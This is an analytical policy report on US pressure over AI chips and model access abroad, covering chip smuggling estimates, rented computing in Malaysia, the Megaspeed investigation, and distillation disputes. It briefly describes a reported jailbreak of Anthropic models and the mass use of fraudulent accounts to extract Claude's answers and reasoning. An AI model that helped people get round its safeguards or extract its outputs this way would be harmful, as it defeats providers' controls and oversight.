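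| Government and issue | What Washington could withhold | What it offered | Who had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Iran, 2018 | Dollars and the US market | Nothing | Thousands of companies |
| UAE, G42, 2023 | Advanced chips | Chips and investment | One state-linked group |
| Netherlands, chip tools, 2023 | US parts and technology | Control of its own licensing | Mainly ASML |
| India, Russian oil, 2025 | The US market | Lower tariffs | A few large refiners |
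| Malaysia, rented computing, 2026 | Advanced chips | Case-by-case licences | Operators of 117 projects |

Governments aligned fully where Washington offered them something of value and they had only one or two companies to get to comply. The EU received no offer and refused. Washington offered India only the removal of a new penalty, which is harder to accept in public than a gain. Malaysia's operators are in a similar position, because the main exemption in the November rule goes to their American competitors. Washington might get more from Malaysia by offering a similar exemption to local operators that open their customer records.

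Domestic industry can push a government toward or away from complying with American pressure. G42 wanted American chips more than Chinese equipment, so its interests matched Emirati policy. ASML wanted to keep selling to China, and the Dutch adopted their export rules late and excluded many older machines. In Malaysia, some operators need Nvidia as a supplier, some need ByteDance as a customer, and many need both.

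The effect of a promise depends on how well the government can enforce it. Singapore can investigate a false export declaration with its existing police and courts. Malaysia could not easily forbid large Chinese rentals even if it wanted to, because it does not know who the tenants are. Mako adds that Chinese companies often own their subsidiaries through the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong, and that regulators in the region often lack the staff and records to trace them.

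Official statements are a poor guide to what companies do. The EU outlawed compliance with US sanctions, but its companies left Iran. India refused to yield, but its largest private refiner cut its purchases. The Dutch agreed to controls, but ASML's sales to China rose for more than a year. These few well-known cases probably leave out governments that quietly gave in to or ignored Washington. In Malaysia, though, the advice to 117 data centre projects is likely to be more useful to operators than Anwar's speeches, and their lenders will pay more attention to BIS than to either.

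## Smuggled chips, offshore subsidiaries and rented computing

Malaysia requires a permit for AI chips that leave the country, but a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. Chinese companies have obtained advanced computing through third countries in three ways:

- Smugglers ship restricted chips to China, which has broken US law since October 2022.
- Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy chips and install them abroad. This has needed a US licence since November 2023, though sellers had some reason to doubt it between May 2025 and May 2026.
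- Chinese companies rent chips that somebody else owns abroad, which was arguably lawful until the rule of November 2026.

Researchers measure how much computing power each route provides in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so a newer B200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100e.

### Diverted shipments

The biggest criminal case concerns the American server maker Super Micro. US prosecutors allege that employees sold US$2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to an intermediary that had no room to store or use so many, and that brokers moved most of them to China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the indictment explicitly traces only US$510 million of servers to China. The Department of Justice (2026) counts seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump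 administration.

The people who sell and forward the servers take most of the legal risk. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, and in 2024 a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops there that claimed to stock them. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so even a broker who fears prison may find the trade worth the risk.

Epoch AI's list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 adds up to about 282,000 H100e. These are the largest, with one smaller case that ended in a guilty plea:

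| Case | Chips | H100e | Value at maker's price | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US$2.5 billion | Charges against several employees |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | US$1.7 billion | Criminal investigation, no charges |
| Singapore servers | 15,600 | 15,600 | US$390 million | Fraud charges against three men |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Not listed | Guilty plea |

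Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the total, and no court has ruled on either. The Singapore row combines two entries in the list that add up to US$390 million, the value Zuhair gives for the fraud case in *NVIDIA’s “High-End” AI Servers Worth $390 Million Apparently End Up in Malaysia*. Both chip counts work out at exactly US$25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI probably derived them from the value of the servers. It is also unclear whether the servers stayed in Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said his government did not know (Fortune, 2025).

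Officials and researchers have directly observed much smaller amounts. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). They intercepted another US$12.2 million of servers in October (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth US$13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, had bought 56 restricted chips in about six months.

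### How researchers estimate the smuggling they cannot see

CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI reused the method with ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Taking values near the middle of those ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, gives a total of 120,000. With the same 75 vendors, the total would be about 15,000 at 204 chips each and 900,000 at 12,000 chips each.

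Epoch AI also estimated the scale of smuggling from its list of alleged cases. It discounted the list for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e smuggled to the end of 2025, which implies that roughly 130,000 H100e remained on the list after the discount. If only a tenth of smuggling came to light, the same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million, and if four-fifths did, about 165,000.

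The vendor method gives 700,000, and combining the two methods gives 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing in China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 452,000. The table shows medians in H100e, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
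| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in numbers of chips, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried newer models, with Blackwells making up about half of the 2025 chips. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents, although CNAS thought about a third were older A100s, each worth roughly a third of an H100. New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges.

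The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's vendor model. Customs records are a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded US$3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion leaving for China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the US$3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, though the criminal cases probably already cover some of those chips.

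Differences in how the two countries record trade could also explain part of the sixfold gap, but probably not all of it. China may have recorded where servers were made, while Malaysia recorded where they were first sent. A server assembled in Penang and sold lawfully through Singapore could then appear only in the Chinese figures.

Malaysia's own imports are weaker evidence of smuggling, because a country that is building data centres would import a lot of chips even if it re-exported none of them. According to SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025), Malaysia imported US$6.45 billion of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip used for AI) in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. TrendForce (2025) found that three months of these imports equalled about an eighth of Nvidia's expected revenue for the quarter.

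### Purchases by subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company that buys chips through a Malaysian subsidiary doesn't need to smuggle them into China, because its engineers can use them over a network. The parent, the subsidiary and the seller all take part, but the seller carries most of the legal risk.

The best-known figure for this route, "hundreds of thousands" of chips in about a year, comes from one person in the chip supply chain who spoke to Reuters (Tolomia 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). An anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" was circulating in Washington at the time. Nvidia told Reuters that BIS's May 2026 guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter about the licence requirement. If Nvidia followed that letter, the subsidiaries must have bought their chips from server makers or distributors, which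 makes a very large total harder to believe.

The trade was big enough to hide purchases on that scale. At US$34,000 a chip, the average value in Megaspeed's import records, 200,000 chips would cost US$6.8 billion, about what Malaysia spent on GPUs in those four months of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) suggests that subsidiaries could explain the jump in Malaysia's imports. But the jump came in March 2025, two months before the enforcement pause that created the doubt, so it must have had another cause.

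### Rented computing

Renting involved the least legal risk and probably supplied the most computing. Operators in South-east Asia and Japan owned the chips and rented computing to Chinese customers, including some of China's largest technology companies. Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes these deals as "perfectly legal" under the rules of the time. BIS could have stopped them by attaching conditions to chip exports but generally did not. Operators still had to screen customers against sanctions lists and avoid prohibited uses, such as military ones.

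Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider US$1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The Shanghai company INF Tech uses the 2,300 Blackwells it rents from Indosat for financial and scientific AI. Tan thinks 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. At about 36,000 TPP a chip, INF Tech's rental is still nearly seven times the November rule's threshold, and Tencent's is 45 times the threshold. Many customers in the region have signed five- to seven-year contracts, so the rule affects deals that both sides expected to last into the 2030s.

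Some customers also sent staff abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models there. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the government was checking the story. Renting the computing power was not obviously illegal, though.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It added up the clusters identified in news reports and tender documents, then multiplied the total to allow for unreported ones. The largest identified cluster is one that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e, based on reported deals, and an upper bound of 9 million. For the upper bound, King took the 20 million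 H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips that cloud companies do not own, chips sold to China and chips that American AI labs use. The upper bound assumes that Chinese companies were renting every remaining chip, so she considers a figure near the lower bound more likely.

Electricity provides a rough check on these figures. Half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market. If all of that half powered AI servers, it could run about 530,000 H100s, or Blackwell chips equivalent to almost a million H100s, not counting the power used for cooling. But much of it hosts online shops, video and ordinary storage, so the total could be 1 million only if Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing outside Malaysia, as the Tencent deal suggests.

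Adding the totals for the three routes would count some chips twice, because ChinaTalk's figure for rented computing includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad, which overlap with subsidiaries' purchases. Chinese companies seem able to train large models on distant clusters. ChinaTalk doubts this because data takes time to travel, but the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-east Asia.

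### Megaspeed

Megaspeed could be a smuggler, a disguised Chinese subsidiary, an ordinary computing rental company or some combination of these. The Thai newspaper Thairath, citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, reports that Megaspeed imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The shipments held about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centres counted about 86,000.

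The suspicion of smuggling rests mainly on the difference of 50,000 chips. Some of those chips could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. The records also combine two countries, so a server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia might count twice. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China, which would shrink its list of alleged cases by about two-fifths.

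Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other customers, and a spokesperson quoted by Crypto News Navigator said its services were permitted cloud activity. That was a reasonable defence for the rentals before November 2026. It would not help if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, because the company would then have needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought after November 2023, even if none left Malaysia. C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had such ties, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reports that Megaspeed bought its hardware through Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Washington had blacklisted Inspur, but Aivres could lawfully buy and resell Nvidia products as an American company.

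In June 2025 BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, according to the Department of Justice, which then took over the criminal investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS investigators that August. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) adds that the investigators declined to meet Nvidia's lawyer, and that Commerce paused its work later in the year because the Justice Department asked it to. Such a request is normal when a criminal case begins, so the pause alone doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the inquiry. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

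By 1 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, although BIS had put it on the Entity List. The company has pledged to cooperate with the US investigation (Scripps News, 2026). Malaysia is also reviewing whether companies re-exported chips in breach of its own law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

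### Why chips are harder to reroute than bearings

Traders who supplied Russia could switch distributors, but Nvidia designs almost all of the most sought-after AI chips and can refuse specific buyers. The Super Micro case suggests that proxies avoided such refusals by dealing with companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers. The small number of suppliers made smuggling harder, but it evidently didn't stop shipments of tens of thousands of chips.

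Large orders draw attention. Epoch AI cites a broker whose US$120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Small shipments suit universities better than leading AI companies, because training a large model takes thousands of matching chips in one building. Investigators who find a smuggled chip can use its serial number to trace its first buyer. Nvidia will not repair smuggled clusters, although ChinaTalk notes that other engineers may be able to.

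Chips have one advantage for smugglers, which is that they cost little to ship relative to their value. A server with eight H100s fits on a pallet and costs about US$200,000. The profits seem to have been large enough to overcome the other obstacles. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggling added roughly 55 per cent to the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. In Russia, extra sales from friendly countries made up for about half of the loss from the export bans. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases a determined buyer recovered a substantial amount.

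The two trades may now be connected. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese resellers that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong, including at least one that says its stock comes from Malaysia. These offers are advertisements and do not prove that any chips were delivered.

Renting has no real counterpart in the Russian trade. A trader has to carry a bearing across a border before a Russian factory can use it, but a Chinese developer needs only the results of a calculation, so the chip can stay in Johor. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and neither side had to conceal the deal while it was lawful. But the United States can still cut off access to a rented chip, which it cannot do once a chip has been smuggled into Shenzhen. Tan argues that the United States can use this leverage only once, since a cut-off would push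 China to replace American chips faster.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Chinese companies that lose access to chips in third countries can buy domestic ones, mainly from Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates that by early 2026 China had acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, together equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100s. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers bring its estimate for all domestic chips to about 900,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

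These figures may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk counts each 910C as 0.77 of an H100 based on its specifications, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At 60 per cent, the 910Cs would be worth 390,000 H100e instead of 500,000. Even at the higher figure, the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count would not be enough to replace the 1 million H100e that it thinks Chinese companies use abroad.

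Huawei's production is growing, but Nvidia's is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Operators in third countries would find it even harder to switch to Chinese chips, because Chinese suppliers have few to spare for export.

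Chinese companies have two better substitutes for now. They can buy H200s under the January 2026 policy, though King reports that US licences are capped at 75,000 chips per customer. At that limit, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could together import 225,000, less than a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented computing. They can also rent chips inside the United States, which the November rule seems not to restrict. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. He thinks they had preferred third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil, so some may still choose to use weaker chips in China.

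## Restrictions on access to AI models

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train a strong model may still be able to use someone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, so they can cut users off. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. A trillion weights stored at eight bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

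A provider can end access to a hosted model within hours, while installed chips are harder to withdraw. Nobody can duplicate a chip, but customers who lose model access can sometimes buy it back from a reseller or train their own model on the answers they have already collected.

### How providers shut customers out

A provider can most easily check where a request comes from. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but its API often answered requests from China anyway. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that the company would start blocking these requests on 9 July 2024.

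OpenAI's block changed little for many developers. *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, an article by Lu for ChinaTalk, describes developers who already connected through servers abroad or paid resellers to forward their requests. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also sold OpenAI's models to businesses in China through a cloud service it ran with a local partner. On 25 June, the day many developers learned of the block, Microsoft published a guide for moving to that service. Lu attributes this to sales targets in China, which Microsoft's staff had and OpenAI's did not.

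Chinese rivals tried to win the same customers with free offers. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, gave away 150 million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), and Baidu made its best model free for the first time. Developers had put up with unreliable connections to keep using OpenAI's models, so Lu doubted that they thought the local ones were as good. The gap between American and Chinese models was wider then than it is now.

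Blocking access by location does not stop Chinese companies that operate abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. A Singapore start-up in which two Chinese companies each hold 30 per cent is therefore barred. One with a single Chinese shareholder at 45 per cent may be allowed, unless that shareholder controls it by other means.

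No US law required Anthropic to bar Chinese-owned entities. Its main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also wanted to stop customers from using Claude to train competing models, for both commercial and security reasons. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) put the company's value at US$183 billion, and an executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions. A Singapore start-up that loses access this way has no licence to apply for and no agency to appeal to, because it lost its supplier through a contract change.

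An ownership test also works only if the provider knows who its customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign users. Tracing the owners of a customer who pays US$20 a month would cost more than the customer brings in, so providers probably do it only for large accounts.

### The order of June 2026

BIS had first tried to control models in January 2025, through a published rule that required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, for example by copying them to a foreign data centre. Foreign customers could still have used the models through an interface. BIS never enforced this control and removed it in November 2026, five months after the government had taken a different approach with Anthropic.

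On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

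Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, presumably because it could not tell which customers were foreign. Dropping lawful business in this way is called overcompliance, but the order made it almost unavoidable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. A cautious employer following this advice might bar foreign staff from models they may lawfully use.

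The government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks it plausible that the government wanted to stop the release for Americans too and used export controls because they were the tool available.

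The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Limits on first releases will probably provoke fewer protests than the June order did, because customers abroad don't lose a model they already have.

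### How Europe and India reacted

*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Americans had lost the models too, but the order did discriminate, and a provider able to check nationality would have cut off only foreigners. Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for Europe to have its own AI. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because of the security risks they posed.

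The Decoder reports that European experts disagreed about what to do next, and that Europe lacks large data centres, power generation and competitive AI companies. Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, judged the short-run loss small because GPT-5.5 was still available, open models were only months behind, and most businesses did not need the strongest model. The exception was cyberdefence, where defenders want to find flaws before attackers with equally good models do. The EU had already waited about two months longer than a first group of American organisations for access to Mythos.

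Shamir suggests that Europe could gain leverage by hosting the data centres that American developers need. That would make a cut-off more expensive for the developers, but Washington could still restrict access to the servers. The June order applied to the company and to the nationality of the user, so Anthropic would have had to refuse German users whether its servers were in Frankfurt or Virginia.

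India is Anthropic's second-largest market. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a national fund of 500 billion rupees (about US$5 billion) a year and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models. These reactions came in the first two days after the shutdown. The models were back within three weeks, which removed much of the urgency. A company choosing a supplier for several years may still consider that the service disappeared on a Friday evening without notice.

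### Resale and distillation

Resellers do for AI models what intermediaries do in trade with Russia. They open accounts where the provider allows it and forward other people's requests for a fee. They have no goods to store or ship, and if a provider closes one account, they can open another.

Customers also take a risk when they buy access to American models through third-party sellers. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that these sellers may keep users' data, encrypt it badly or supply a different model from the one advertised. The ministry has its own reasons to discourage reliance on American AI, but a user who sees only the answers would find it hard to tell which model produced them.

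In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them. American providers' terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary busy user. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their models.

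The US government then took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on an April White House memo. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA claimed that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

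China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the two governments were about to hold talks. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained V3 on web data and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models.

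The ministry's reply does not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the strongest part of the American case because the providers can see them in their own records. The claim about the "core" is much harder to support. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 900 times as many. Those answers would have cost about US$240,000 at US$15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 list price for its mid-range model.

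Even a small amount of distilled text can improve a model substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model, and the resulting model beat an OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. The Alibaba model was already strong, and the new examples mostly taught it to reason at greater length. The experiment also supports Beijing's point that distillation is common, since most of the researchers worked at American institutions. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how well their models would have done without the American answers.

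Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at detecting distillation. Anthropic has since made distillation harder. From October 2026, it stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to draw out the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese models should start to fall further behind.

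### Chinese models that anyone can download

Chinese developers have so far been catching up. DW puts their lag at a few months, down from as much as five years, and reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, shown in Shanghai in July 2026, rivals Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. *Two Loops*, a 2026 paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. On that view, Chinese developers may lose revenue by giving models away while the country as a whole gains.

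Users adopt these models mainly because they are cheap. Tom's Hardware reports that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses Kimi and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and that its chief executive said this had cut AI spending nearly in half while usage rose. Coinbase can buy any American model, so it was not responding to a restriction. The popularity of Chinese models is therefore a poor measure of how many users have moved to them for fear of a cut-off. A better measure would compare adoption before and after 12 June in countries that rely on Anthropic to different degrees, but nobody seems to have published one.

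The Coinbase case also shows how little existing export controls affect published weights. BIS put Zhipu, the developer of GLM, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the listing restricts what others may send to Zhipu, so it does not stop companies from downloading its models. Zhou found that by mid-October 2026 Washington had listed no Chinese developer in response to the distillation allegations, although such a step had been rumoured for two months. A listing would make it harder for the developer to get chips but would not remove its models from companies' servers.

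An outright ban on Chinese models would be difficult to enforce within the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, app stores and payment companies could restrict the hosted services, but a business that runs the weights on its own machines sends no data to China that officials could look for. The administration is also divided. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes proposals that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Opponents, including David Sacks, suspect that the leading American laboratories want the government to remove their cheapest competitors.

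### Pressure on other governments

In April 2026 the State Department sent its diplomats a cable meant to warn other governments of the risks of using AI models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* quotes the cable, and the quoted passages contain no threat of a penalty.

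A draft letter that leaked in August contained a threat of exclusion from Pax Silica, a US initiative on supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes observers who call the demand coercive and expect it to split supply chains. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described the demand as one Washington was about to make.

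The threat was aimed at governments that sign up to China's AI framework, but signing up has little to do with which models their companies use. A Thai bank could run Alibaba's Qwen model on its own servers whether or not Thailand joined the framework. It is also unclear what an excluded country would lose. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers in exchange for chips and investment, whereas Pax Silica promises its members cooperation on supply chains.

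Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports an apparent success for Washington: 35 countries had signed the initiative's Declaration on AI Opportunity by late June. But Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told an Axios panel that demands for national control over AI would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open models, at least at the margin. Many Western and some Asian governments have banned their officials from using DeepSeek, which also looks like a success for Washington. However, they cited data privacy, and Australia, Taiwan and South Korea acted in early 2025, more than a year before the cable. The bans mostly don't apply to private companies, and Dawn notes that DeepSeek's models have remained among the most used on international platforms for open models.

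### Are model providers like banks?

The studies of banks are the sanctions evidence that best fits model access. A provider, like a bank, holds an account for each customer and can refuse the next transaction without involving customs. There are few leading providers, and officials can reach their chief executives within hours. Providers also tend to refuse whole categories of customer, as the large Chinese banks did when they stopped taking yuan from Russian firms. Some of the business that banks and providers refused moved to smaller intermediaries.

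Restricting access to AI models differs from restricting access to dollars because models are easier to replace. A Russian importer can pay in yuan only if its supplier and both their banks accept yuan, which slowed the move away from dollars. A company can change models without anyone else's agreement, though it has to test the new model and adapt its software. Lu reports that this expense was the main obstacle to switching until Chinese providers began to subsidise it.

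The table gives invented yearly figures for two companies that each pay US$300,000 for an American model worth US$1 million to them. Running a downloaded model instead would cost US$150,000.

| Use | Gain from the American model | Gain from a downloaded model | Loss if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | US$700,000 | US$650,000 | US$50,000 |
| Finding security flaws | US$700,000 | US$150,000 | US$550,000 |

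With no substitute, both companies would lose US$700,000. The downloaded model is worth US$800,000 to the first company, so losing the American model would cost it very little, and a threat to withdraw the American model would hardly change which customers or suppliers it deals with. The downloaded model is worth only US$300,000 to the second company, so that company is still heavily exposed. Exposure should therefore be highest in cyberdefence and other work where a lag of a few months matters, and it would rise everywhere if the lag grew.

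Model weights can be copied freely, but the chips needed to run large models are subject to US export controls. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, just fits into the memory of one server with eight H200 chips. Such a server has about 1 per cent of the computing power that triggers the November rule on Chinese tenants, but a Malaysian company can now buy one only if its supplier holds a US licence. The company may find it easier to rent a server from an American cloud provider, and some of these providers also offer Chinese models.

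## What pressure does to the view of AI development abroad

US officials can find a company that rents a server from an American cloud provider more easily than one that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Secondary pressure moves users between these options, so it also changes how much AI development abroad US officials can see.

### Who can see what

People who work on AI safety need to know where large clusters of chips are and who uses them, so they know whom to ask. Early news of a very large training run gives them time to prepare before the model exists. Test results and incident reports tell them what a finished model can do and how it has failed. The table shows who has this information about Chinese developers that use chips in third countries.

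| | Chipmaker | Cloud provider | Host state | US agencies | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of clusters | First buyers, some sites | Its own sites | Building and power approvals | Licence files, inspections | Satellite images, press reports |
| Users | Rarely | Account holders | Rarely | Tenants named in licence files | Leaks, tender documents |
| Large training runs | No | Patterns of use | No | Intelligence, company contacts | Developers' own papers |
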